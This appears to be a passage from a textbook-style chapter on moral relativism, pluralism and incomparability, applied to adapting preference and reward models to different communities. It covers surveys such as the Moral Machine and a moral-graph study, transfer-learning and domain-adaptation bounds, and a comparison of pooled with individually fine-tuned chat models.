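Relativism is a claim about what makes moral judgments true, while pluralism is about how many basic values there are. A pluralist can therefore say that a community is mistaken, for example because it ignores cruelty altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that, for a relativist, a judgment such as "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another.

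The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" to describe how even careful reasoners in free societies reach different religious and moral outlooks, because evidence is complex and people's experiences differ. A monist could accept this and still believe that only one of those outlooks is correct.

### Four sources of disagreement

Communities that share a value can make different choices because they hold different beliefs about facts. In the 2010s, many Somali-American parents in Minnesota refused the measles vaccine for their children because they had heard that it caused autism. Other parents in the state accepted the vaccine because they, too, wanted to protect their children. Similarly, people who agree that killing a person is wrong may disagree about abortion because they hold different religious beliefs about when a foetus has a soul.

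Communities can share values but weight them differently. Visitors to the Moral Machine website generally preferred to spare the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in the Eastern cluster of countries than in the Southern one. Everyone could see from the pictures who would die, so different beliefs about the outcome probably don't explain the gap. People may still have had different ideas about things like how many good years an old person has left.

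One community can hold a value that another doesn't recognise. For decades the Anangu, the traditional owners of Uluru in central Australia, asked visitors not to climb the rock because it is sacred to them. Many climbed it anyway, until the national park closed the climb in 2019. To many of them, the rock's sacredness was not even a weak reason to stay down. Other visitors didn't accept that the rock was sacred but stayed down out of respect for their hosts, a value they shared with the Anangu.

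The fact that a gift is cash can count in its favour in one setting and against it in another. Guests at many Chinese weddings are expected to give money, but a guest who hands the host the same amount after a dinner party in London will probably offend. This is an example of what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls holism about reasons, the view that a feature that supports an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. He compares it with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue.

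Ross would disagree, since he thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. His defenders can say that a gift's merit lies in honouring the host, which cash does at the wedding but not at the dinner. On this view, honouring the host always counts in favour of a gift, and only the way to do it varies. Either way, a modeller whose only feature is "the gift is cash" will find that its effect changes sign between the two occasions.

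### Is any disagreement basic?

A disagreement is basic if it would survive agreement on all the relevant facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for one among the Hopi of Arizona and reported his findings in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. The adults he spoke to saw little wrong with this. Brandt tried to find a factual belief that would explain their attitude, such as a belief that animals feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and cautiously concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering.

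Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that this kind of evidence can't show that both sides understood the act in the same way, as Brandt needed it to. He had ruled out a few beliefs, but the game could have had a significance that he never thought to ask about. She also objected to treating a culture as though it had a single moral view that a few informants could report.

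Her objection shows that Brandt had not proved his case, but it doesn't show that the disagreement was about facts. If questioning could never rule out a hidden difference in understanding, fieldwork could never establish that two cultures agree, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a more ambitious argument by Donald Davidson. If a foreign people seemed to hold mostly false beliefs about trees, the most likely explanation would be that someone had mistranslated their word for "tree". Davidson thought the same of moral words, so very widespread moral disagreement would suggest bad translation. Critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing", since people can differ greatly over what is amusing without anyone suspecting a mistranslation.

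A modeller can test whether one factual belief explains a gap between communities by stating the fact in the question. Suppose 65% of the source population and 33% of the target community choose the flat. The modeller then tells new respondents from both groups that the mother would be equally safe in either place, and the shares become 67% and 60%. Most of the gap came from different beliefs about safety. If the shares had not changed, a difference in values would have become more likely, though the gap could still come from some other belief.

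David Wong's pluralistic relativism allows for both agreement and basic disagreement between moralities. He argues that morality has to make cooperation possible and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits how it can do so. Most people are partly self-interested, for example, so any workable morality will include a norm of returning good for good. Several moralities meet these conditions, and Wong thinks more than one of them is true. They typically share values, such as individual rights and the good of the community, but rank them differently. Wong describes some moralities as centred on family and community, and others on individual rights.

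Critics can accept the limits and still reject relativism. If two ways of caring for parents both fall within the limits, it may be true everywhere that both are permissible. Wong's reply draws on what he calls moral ambivalence, in which people sometimes find an opponent's judgment as reasonable as their own and lose confidence that theirs is the only correct one. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the experience could also be a sign that the moral question has an answer nobody yet knows.

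### Does disagreement fade when people give their reasons?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, claim that conflicts between values are often illusory. They recruited 500 Americans who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to ChatGPT and said what the chatbot should consider when replying. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

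A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. If the participant began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their own choices or people they admired, and what they had paid attention to. It used the answers to write a card describing the underlying value, and the participant could edit the card.

Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. In one case, participants agreed that awakening a child's curiosity is wiser than imposing discipline.

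Klingefjord and colleagues report that only about 4% of conflicts remained unresolved. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the same trial, lists 71 possible arrows with enough votes to judge, two of which were dropped because their direction was disputed. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value was in a fair place on the graph.

These figures overstate how far the disagreement faded. Participants judged how a chatbot should advise someone, and the Meaning Alignment Institute says that Republicans and Democrats still had different views about abortion itself. The stories compared only values that a language model had already grouped as plausible improvements on one another, so sharply opposed values may never have been paired. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge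 that a convincing story could sway people. Showing some participants an equally good story that ran in the opposite direction would measure how much the stories swayed them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on the method, describes it as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria beneath them. But for someone who believes that a foetus is a person, "abortion is murder" expresses the belief on which the rest of their position depends. Removing the slogan takes the disagreement out of the data without resolving it.

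All the participants were Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that the method has not been tested in very different cultures such as Nigeria and China. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that people who give opposite answers to a World Values Survey question about science and faith might agree much more if someone asked for their reasons, but this trial did not test that. The interviews show that people can usually say more about what they value than a survey answer records, since 97% of participants ended up with a card.

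### When neither option is better

Some conflicts may have no right answer, even for one person with all the facts. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common unit measures them both, and options incomparable if no relation of comparison, such as "better than" or "as good as", holds between them. Options can be comparable even when the values involved are incommensurable. As Bernard Williams pointed out, people weigh beauty against cost without measuring both in terms of some third thing.

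The main argument for incomparability is the small-improvement argument. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, introduce it by asking whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive. In the elder-care example it runs as follows:

1. Staying in the flat is not better than moving in with the daughter, and moving in is not better than staying.
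2. The same flat with a slightly larger kitchen is better than the flat as it is.
3. The flat with the larger kitchen is still not better than the daughter's home.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So, by steps 2, 3 and 4, the flat and the daughter's home are not equally good.
6. So, by steps 1 and 5, neither is better and they are not equally good.

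Many philosophers conclude that the two options can't be compared. That conclusion requires a further assumption, the trichotomy thesis, that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang rejects this thesis and argues for a fourth relation, parity. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the greater artist. Mozart is comparable with a very bad sculptor, because he is clearly greater. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small difference in talent can't make the next sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo must then be comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, they are on a par.

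That argument resembles a paradox about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet losing all of them does. John Broome and others suspect that vagueness also explains the small-improvement argument. On their view, it may be indeterminate whether the flat is better than the daughter's home, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If so, the claim in steps 1 and 3 that neither is better is too strong. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that we can't use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

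Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but thinks hard choices differ from borderline cases of a vague word. People can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but a family that decides to call one home "better" still faces the same question about what to do. Flanigan and Halstead defend a further possibility, that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and people can't know which.

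#### What a forced choice records

Respondents will answer a survey that offers only A and B, whichever of these philosophers is right. If half of them choose the flat over the daughter's home, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two options equal rewards, just as it would if everyone thought them equally good.

A small improvement can expose the mistake. Suppose 90% choose the flat with the larger kitchen over the original flat, but only 55% choose it over the daughter's home. If the original flat and the daughter's home had equal rewards, 90% should choose the improved flat in both cases. The table shows the result of fitting one set of rewards to all three comparisons, with the same number of answers to each.

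| Comparison | Share choosing the first option | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Improved flat or original flat | 90% | 78% |
| Original flat or daughter's home | 50% | 38% |
| Improved flat or daughter's home | 55% | 67% |

The model now predicts that people prefer the daughter's home to the original flat by 62% to 38%, although their answers split evenly. More answers in the same proportions would only make the modeller more confident in the error.

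The same pattern would appear if half the community firmly preferred each home and hardly anybody cared about the kitchen. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help distinguish these cases. People with firm preferences should repeat their choices, while those who picked arbitrarily will often switch, although some may repeat an arbitrary choice to seem consistent. A survey could also let people answer that neither option is better, and then offer those who do the improved flat. Those who thought the options equally good should now take it. Those who still can't choose may see the options as incomparable, on a par or vaguely related, and their answers can't show which.

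### What a change of weights can express

Many adaptation methods keep the same features and change only how much each one counts. They are best suited to the case above where communities share values but weight them differently.

| Difference between the communities | What new weights can do |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | Imitate the difference until the beliefs or circumstances change |
| Weights on shared values | Express it |
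| A value only one community recognises | Express it if a feature already measures that value |
| A consideration whose direction depends on the setting | Express it only if the features distinguish the settings |
| Options that members find incomparable | Nothing, since any weights place every option on one scale |

The first row can mislead a modeller for a long time. If people in the target community believe that old people are unsafe alone, the fitted model may give autonomy a low weight and predict their choices well. Suppose the town then installs alarms that people trust, and many of them switch to the flat. The model will go on recommending the daughter's home, because it treated a fear of accidents as indifference to independence. (The next section works out what the other failures mean for a model's predictions.)

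### Does a local norm have authority?

Even a model that predicts a community's judgments perfectly does not determine what anyone should do. If 67% of the community think the mother should move in with her daughter, it does not follow that the mother, the daughter or an advice service has any reason to act on that view.

Relativism has trouble specifying who the community is, although it may seem to settle the matter in the community's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose religion and nation hold opposite views on abortion. It also raises the question of whether a dissident who challenges a society's basic standards is automatically wrong. A relativist could say that the binding standards are those that reasonable, well-informed members would accept, but one can then ask why the views of reasonable, well-informed outsiders don't count.

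Relativism does not give outsiders a general reason to avoid judging or interfering with a community's morality. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, distinguishes the claim that there is no single true morality from normative relativism, the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. If moral truths vary between societies, the duty to be tolerant may hold in only some of them.

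Pluralists can give local norms a more modest authority. Mourners traditionally wear black in Britain and white in much of India. Neither colour is morally better, but a guest who ignores the custom may seem disrespectful to a grieving family. People have a reason to follow the local custom because it is how people there show respect, which matters in both places.

#### The case from self-government

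The people who live under a rule have a claim to decide what it should be. They know their circumstances and bear the consequences, and an outsider who overrules them denies them a say in how they live together. They have this claim even if their rule isn't the best one. A town may be entitled to spend its care budget on helping families house their parents, even if sheltered flats would do slightly more good. Wong once proposed a related principle, that we shouldn't interfere with others unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.

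One reply is that self-government gives a reason to respect a community's decisions, but nobody ever decided on many of its norms, such as the expectation that daughters give up their jobs. A survey majority isn't a decision either, since the respondents answered a researcher's questions separately, without debate and without knowing that their answers would bind anyone. Defenders can reply that members keep a custom alive by following it and could let it lapse, but this is true only if they can stop without being punished.

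#### The objection from oppressed minorities

Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing Native American community in New Mexico, once gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but refused it to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member whose children were refused, took the pueblo to court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not allow her to bring the suit in federal court, and gave weight to the pueblo's right to govern itself.

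If the argument from self-government rests on people having a say in the rules they live under, it gives little support to the rule in cases like this, where some members had no fair chance to shape it. Even an apparent consensus may not strengthen the argument, because people with few alternatives sometimes come to endorse the norms that hold them back.

Defenders of local authority reply that outsiders have often misjudged who is oppressed, and that outside pressure can make reform harder by making dissidents look disloyal. These are good reasons to be cautious about interfering, but they don't show that Martinez had any reason to accept the rule. Wong's limits suggest a compromise in which a community may choose among moralities that meet everyone's basic needs, but can't claim authority for one that sacrifices some members for the rest.

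An advice service can apply part of this by looking separately at what the people who would carry the burden prefer. If 67% of the community favour the daughter's home but only 30% of working-age daughters do, the overall figure is a poor reason to recommend it. The argument from self-government is also much stronger for the town's care budget, which everyone shares, than for one woman's letter about where she will live. The service can tell her what her neighbours would expect and let her decide how much their opinion matters.

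## When shared features cannot represent a community

A modeller can use shared features with local weights to fit a community that values the same things as the source population but in different proportions. When communities differ in other ways, collecting more local answers reduces the adapted model's error from the small sample, but not its error from the features or from restrictions on their weights.

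### A value that no feature measures

Suppose people in the target community of the elder-care example also give a weight of 1.0 to religious observance, meaning how easily the mother can attend worship and keep her dietary rules. Their weights on autonomy, family duty and cost are still 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3.

In half of the local letters the daughter lives beside the mother's temple, and in the other half the mother's own flat is beside it. The reward gap in favour of moving in is 1.7 in the first kind of letter and −0.3 in the second, so 85% of people choose the move in the first kind and 43% in the second. The three features have the same values in both kinds, so the model must predict the same percentage for both. Its best prediction is 64%, which is 21 percentage points off for each kind.

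This adds 0.044 to the expected squared error at any sample size, while sampling noise adds about 0.23/n for n answers. With six answers, the noise is already smaller. With 200, it makes up less than 3% of the total.

The problem is harder to notice when observance is correlated with a feature the model already has. If the daughter lives beside the temple in every local letter, the fitted weight on family duty will be 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the model will predict held-out answers well. But for a new letter in which the mother's flat is beside the temple instead, the model predicts that 85% will choose the move, when only 43% do.

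Adding a feature for observance removes the error. If people can describe the value in words, a language model can score replies on it, as Adams and colleagues' method does for care and fairness. The local sample then has to supply only one more weight. With 200 comparisons split between the two kinds of letter, the standard error of that weight would be about 0.17, so a true weight of 1.0 would be easy to detect. It is harder to discover that observance matters. Asking people a few open questions about why they chose as they did may help more with this than collecting another hundred comparisons.

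### Two values merged into one

When a developer learns the features from people's choices, the features can also fail to represent a value separately because everyone in the source population trades it off against another value at the same rate. Suppose all source users weigh autonomy and family duty in the ratio 1.0 to 0.4 and differ only in how strongly they feel about them. Their choices then depend on these two values only through the sum a + 0.4f, where a is the autonomy score and f is the family duty score. A single feature for that sum is enough to fit their choices, so training need not learn a and f separately.

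| Advice | Autonomy | Family duty | Learned feature | True reward in the target community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both values | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Stay in her own flat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Move in with her daughter | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Serves neither value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People in the target community prefer the daughter's home to the flat, and they prefer advice that serves both values to advice that serves neither. If the learned feature has a positive weight, the model ranks the flat above the daughter's home. A negative weight corrects that but also makes the model rank advice that serves neither value above advice that serves both.

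If the local sample is split equally between these two comparisons, the best weight is 0.71, even with a million local answers. The model then predicts that 60% will choose the flat over the daughter's home, when only 33% do, and that 73% will choose "both" over "neither", when 85% do.

If separate scores for autonomy and family duty exist, the modeller can use them in place of the merged feature, and a modest local sample is enough again. Otherwise, the modeller could fit local weights directly to the numbers from which training built the feature. LoRe has 4,096 of these, and 200 local comparisons are far too few to determine a weight for each. The remaining option is to relearn the features with source data from people who weigh the two values in different ratios.

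### How varied the source population must be

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) analyzes how varied the training tasks must be for shared features to transfer to a new task. In its setting, a developer learns shared features from t tasks with n observations each, freezes them, and fits a new task with m observations. A task can be one person or one community. If none of the training tasks depends on some component of the features, the developer can't tell the true component from a false one using the data, and transfer fails for a new task that needs it.

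For yes-or-no answers and features that are weighted sums, their bound on the new task's excess error is, apart from constants and logarithms,

(1/ν) × (√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m)

Here d is the number of measurements that describe each option and r is the number of shared features. The diversity measure ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ over the training tasks' weight vectors w. It measures how much the weights spread in the direction where they spread least. The local sample size m appears only in the last term, so more local answers can't make up for poorly learned features. If every source user weights the features in the same ratio, ν is zero and the bound is infinite.

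Suppose some source users have the target community's weights, (0.5, 1.2), and the rest have (1.0, 0.4). If the first group makes up half of the users, ν is 0.20. It falls to 0.08 when that share is 10%, and to 0.009 when it is 1%. Keeping the first part of the bound at the same level as in the 50% case takes about seven times as many answers per user at 10%, and nearly 600 times as many at 1%. The actual requirement may be lower, since this is an upper bound. Still, a developer who wants features that carry over would probably gain more by recruiting from unusual communities than by collecting more answers from the majority.

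When the source is large and varied, using the shared features gives a bound proportional to √(r/m), compared with √(d/m) for learning the new task from scratch. With d = 4,096 measurements and r = 6 features, the shared features reduce the number of local answers, m, needed for the same bound by a factor of about 680.

The result also affects how many communities a developer needs. An earlier bound by Maurer and colleagues fell only as the number of tasks grew, which would mean that more answers from the same countries could not improve adaptation to a new one. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound falls with the total number of observations, so a limited number of countries can be enough if their weights point in sufficiently different directions. Six features require at least six countries. Tripuraneni and colleagues' definition of diversity covers many models and losses. For weighted sums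 and squared error, it reduces to a condition that Du and colleagues had used.

Their guarantee assumes that every task has the same mix of cases and that the true features are among those that training could have learned. Diversity therefore doesn't help with religious observance if nothing in the model's input records it.

#### Kang's theorem

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when variety among users is enough for good recommendations. The paper studies reward factorization with a fixed set of users. In each round, one user sends a query and chooses one of several replies, and the system refits the shared features and every user's weights. Regret is the reward the user would lose by getting the model's top-ranked reply instead of the best one for them.

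The theorem requires the users' weights to span the reward directions that can change the best reply. Let g be the difference between a reply's false and true features, so that using the false features changes user i's reward for that reply by w_i · g. For all false features that would noticeably worsen the recommendations while leaving every user's weights almost the same, the average of (w_i · g)² over users and replies must stay above a fixed positive number. Otherwise, features that lead to bad recommendations could predict users' choices almost as well as the true features. The condition always holds if the users' weights span every direction in the feature space.

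When the condition holds, Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the system learns only from logged comparisons, the number it needs to bring expected regret down to ε grows only as log(1/ε). When the condition fails, worst-case total regret for any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so this lower bound is twice as high after a million rounds as after a thousand.

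The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of the shared features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two replies. The possible features and weights must form a bounded, closed set that contains the true ones. Each user's best reply to a query must also beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin, which excludes any query whose best replies a user finds equally good or incomparable.

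Kang describes the diversity condition as necessary and sufficient, but two results in the appendix cast doubt on whether it is necessary. A lemma that uses only the assumptions about the model family and the margin proves that any model whose recommendations are worse by a given amount must also predict users' choices worse by some fixed amount. A theorem then proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Together, these results appear to imply that the condition always holds under those assumptions, in which case the logarithmic bound would never apply.

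The merged feature shows why this could happen. A model that has only the feature a + 0.4f still ranks every reply correctly for source users, because they all weigh the two values in that ratio. It makes mistakes only for users with a different ratio, and Kang's theorem doesn't cover new users. Tripuraneni and colleagues' result is more relevant to adapting a model to a new community.

Kang also simulated ten users with varied weights on ten features, running 400,000 rounds once at each of three settings. At one setting, total regret reached 37,805 after about 103,000 rounds and did not rise again. At the other two, it rose by less than 1% in the second half of the run. None of the simulations tested users who lacked the required diversity.

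### A feature that counts the other way

In some communities, people might see an old woman living alone as a sign that her family has abandoned her. Suppose people in one such community give autonomy a weight of −0.5. If two pieces of advice differ only in autonomy, 38% of people there choose the one with more of it. LoRe's local weights can't be negative, so if autonomy is one of its features, the lowest possible weight is zero and the lowest share it can predict is 50%. More local answers only push the weight more firmly to zero.

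LoRe's weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, so every reward it can assign is a weighted average of the rewards from its shared features. Training has to choose features whose averages fit the source users, but nothing in the data requires those averages to represent preferences outside the source users' range. If some source users disliked autonomy, training may have produced a feature whose reward falls as autonomy rises, and a new community that dislikes autonomy can put its weight on that feature. If all the source users' weights on autonomy lay between 0.2 and 1.0, LoRe might be unable to represent a community with a weight of 0.1, even though that weight is positive.

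The fix is to allow negative weights, as Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model does, or to include each feature in both orientations, as P3L does. Local data can then determine whether the community likes or dislikes a feature. If the options in each comparison differ by one unit of autonomy, 200 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.15, so a weight of −0.5 would normally be distinguishable from zero. With only a handful of answers, requiring non-negative weights may do more good than harm, because it prevents noise from reversing the sign of a feature that nearly everybody likes. A penalty that pulls the weights towards the source average gives similar protection and still lets the sign change once there is enough evidence.

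### A feature whose direction depends on the case

The same feature can also count for an option in one case and against it in another. Suppose people in the target community think a family should hire a carer when the mother is seriously ill, but consider it shirking when she is only frail. Hiring a carer has a weight of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. If two replies differ only in whether they recommend a carer, 73% of people choose the carer when the mother is ill and 27% when she is frail. A model with a single weight for hiring a carer, fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of letter, will have a weight of zero and predict 50% in both cases.

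Adding a feature for whether the mother is ill would change nothing. Both replies to a letter concern the same mother, so the feature has the same value for both and drops out of the reward gap. The model needs the product of the two features:

reward = −1 × (hires a carer) + 2 × (hires a carer) × (mother is ill)

Without that term, a difference in cases can look like a difference in judgments. For example, people in two towns might agree about every case, but 80% of the mothers in the first town's letters are frail, compared with 20% in the second's. In the first town, 36% of answers favour the carer and the fitted weight is −0.57, while in the second, 64% do and the weight is +0.57. A modeller who compared the weights would conclude that the towns hold opposite views about hired care.

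A hundred features have 4,950 pairwise products, far too many for an ordinary local fit. If few of them matter, a lasso correction can include them all, because the local sample required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 5,050 slightly less than doubles it. However, many of the products will be strongly correlated, and the lasso may then pick the wrong one.

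Features that a language model computes from the prompt and reply together may already contain the product, but whether training picks it out still depends on the source users. If none of them judged hired care differently for ill and frail mothers, their choices would not have trained the model to keep the distinction.

### When one prediction must serve both communities

Domain adaptation is the study of how a model trained on one population can work for another. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate a central result that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. For any yes-or-no predictor of a given type,

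target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ* + sampling error

The divergence measures how much the two populations' cases differ in ways that matter for predictors of that type. The joint error λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor of that type can achieve. A covariate shift increases the divergence, while a preference shift can increase λ* even if the cases are identical.

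Suppose 90% of one community and 10% of another approve of an act. Predicting approval for everyone gives error rates of 0.1 in the first community and 0.9 in the second, which sum to 1.0. Predicting disapproval for everyone, or choosing between the two predictions at random, gives the same total. Predicting approval for the first community and disapproval for the second gives an error rate of 0.1 in each, for a total of 0.2.

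Sharing a prediction does less harm in the elder-care example, where 65% of the source population and 33% of the target community choose the flat. The best single prediction has a total error of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for separate predictions. Most of the single prediction's error comes from disagreement within each community, which separate predictions wouldn't remove.

The bound is for modellers who have cases from the target community but no judgments. They can estimate the divergence from the cases alone, but they can't estimate λ* without knowing how local people would judge those cases.

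Even when the joint error is high, the correction can be small and learnable from little local data. If the target community disliked everything the source population liked, and to the same degree, multiplying every reward by −1 would fix the model, and a few local answers would reveal this. But the model would then need the community as an input.

#### Hidden context

Pooled datasets often leave that information out. Suppose 80% of the labels come from the first community, where 90% of people approve of the act, and 20% come from the second, where 10% approve. Then 74% of the pooled labels are approvals. A model fitted to them predicts 74% for everybody, which is 16 points too low for the first community and 64 points too high for the second. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues call information that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context".

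Collecting more pooled labels only makes the 74% estimate more precise. Adding features of the act doesn't help either, because both communities are judging the same act. The modeller needs to record who gave each answer, and can then fit separate weights or a separate model for each community. If nobody recorded this, a small new sample from the community can replace it for a single act. If only 10% of a community approve of the act, the chance that at least five of ten randomly chosen members approve is about one in 600.

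The missing context can also be a fact about the case, such as whether the mother has dementia. The modeller can state that fact in the question.

Hidden context can also affect the evaluation of an adapted model. Bose and colleagues warn that the language models commonly used to grade personalised replies are typically trained on pooled choices, so they favour dominant preferences and undervalue minority ones. These graders may therefore give a model lower marks for adapting successfully to a minority community.

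### Making communities look alike

Since a large divergence weakens Ben-David and colleagues' guarantee, many researchers have tried to learn features that make it disappear. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls a representation domain-invariant if its values have the same distribution in the source and target populations. The usual training method minimises

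source error + α × (distance between the two distributions of features)

where α sets how strongly training forces the distributions to match. The method needs no local judgments, which makes it attractive to someone with thousands of local letters and no survey budget.

Zhao and colleagues give a simple example of how shared features can fail, in which each case is a number. Source cases are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the correct answer is yes above −0.5. Target cases are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the correct answer is yes below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every case in both populations, so λ* is zero.

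Adding 1 to every source case and subtracting 1 from every target case spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But the correct answer is now yes in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any rule gets each number right for one population and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1, and reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

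They also prove a lower bound on the total error of any method of this kind when the two communities differ in how often the correct answer is yes. When the match is exact, a predictor that uses only the matched features must answer yes at the same rate, q, in both communities. If the correct answer is yes 90% of the time in one community and 10% in the other, the errors are at least |q − 0.9| and |q − 0.1|, which add up to at least 0.8 for any q.

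With preference data, the matching can remove the information the model needs. Festival names or the way a writer refers to her mother may reveal which community a letter comes from, and so which answer its members would favour. Removing those signs does little harm if the communities judge alike and differ only in, say, dialect. Zhao and colleagues suggest also aligning the rates of yes answers, but that cannot help when two communities give opposite answers to the same case.

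Adding more local letters only makes the match closer. The modeller should instead drop the matching term and collect local judgments, so that the fitted model can reflect whatever distinguishes the communities.

### Telling the failures apart

A modeller can often tell from the local sample whether more answers would help. Sampling error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so halving the sample doubles it. If E₁₀₀ and E₂₀₀ are the average squared errors on held-out answers after fitting to 100 and 200 comparisons, the error with unlimited local data would be about

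2 × E₂₀₀ − E₁₀₀

For example, errors of 0.250 and 0.245 give a limit of 0.240. The modeller should average over many random splits of the sample, because noise can easily hide a difference this small.

Part of the remaining error is ordinary disagreement, which no model can remove. To measure the rest, the modeller can ask 100 people to judge each of a few comparisons and check the predicted shares against the actual ones. In the temple example, the model predicts that 64% will choose letters, but the true share is 43%. With 100 answers, that gap is about four standard errors.

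The pattern of the errors then helps to identify the cause.

| Failure | Sign in the local data | Do more local answers fix it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | People consistently prefer one of two options that have equal scores on every feature | No | A new feature |
| Merged values | Either sign of a weight gets some clear majority preference wrong | No | Separate features, or features relearned from more varied people |
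| Reversed sign | A restricted weight stays at zero, and predictions are too high for options with more of the feature | No | Negative weights |
| Interaction | Predictions are too high in one kind of case and too low in another | No | A product term |
| Opposite judgments of the same case | Predictions are too high for one community and too low for the other | Yes, if the model has separate weights or predictions for each community | Separate weights or a separate model |
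| Hidden context | Answers split sharply for no recorded reason | Only if they come with the missing information | Recording the group or the missing fact |
| Matched features | Accuracy falls as α rises | No | Training without the matching term |

These signs can overlap. For instance, an unmeasured value and an unrecorded subgroup can both leave people split over options with identical scores. Asking respondents for their reasons may distinguish the two.

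If nobody can name what the shared features are missing, the modeller may have to fit a separate local model, which can be small. The modeller could choose half a dozen features with local people and add the source model's reward as one more, with a weight that can be positive or negative. If the source model is still right about cost, for example, the local model can use that information by fitting only one extra weight. That weight will be close to zero if the source model is useless in the community.

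## How much adaptation gains over a pooled model

An adapted model can beat the source model for reasons that have little to do with the target community. For example, fine-tuning on local answers may make replies fuller or friendlier, which people elsewhere would like too. A fairer comparison is with a pooled model, which is fitted to everyone's answers without recording who gave them. If the adapted model does no better than the pooled one, giving the community its own parameters has not helped.

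### Individual and pooled fine-tuning with real people

Kirk and colleagues made this comparison in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries who had first rated chat replies about two years earlier. On each of four subjects, each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The researchers fine-tuned it on the choices of all PRISM participants to make the pooled model. They trained the individual model on the same choices but also learned a short code for each participant, which the model receives before the prompt. Each code is a weighted combination of shared components, much as in reward factorization. The prompted model was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a written description of the participant.

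| Model | Share of trials in which participants chose its first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The individual model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a rating scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on pooled choices produced about three quarters of the individual model's gain over the generic model. When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the individual and pooled models did not differ significantly. The codes were probably still current, since 92% of participants said that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still held.

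The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence against prompting in general, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

Reply length explains much of the difference in how often participants chose each model. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. The odds that a participant chose a reply rose by a factor of 1.57 with each extra 100 characters. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds over the generic model by a factor of about 1.25, compared with actual factors of 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one. The prompted model's shorter replies would multiply its odds by 0.82, close to the actual 0.80. After the researchers adjusted for length,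 the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

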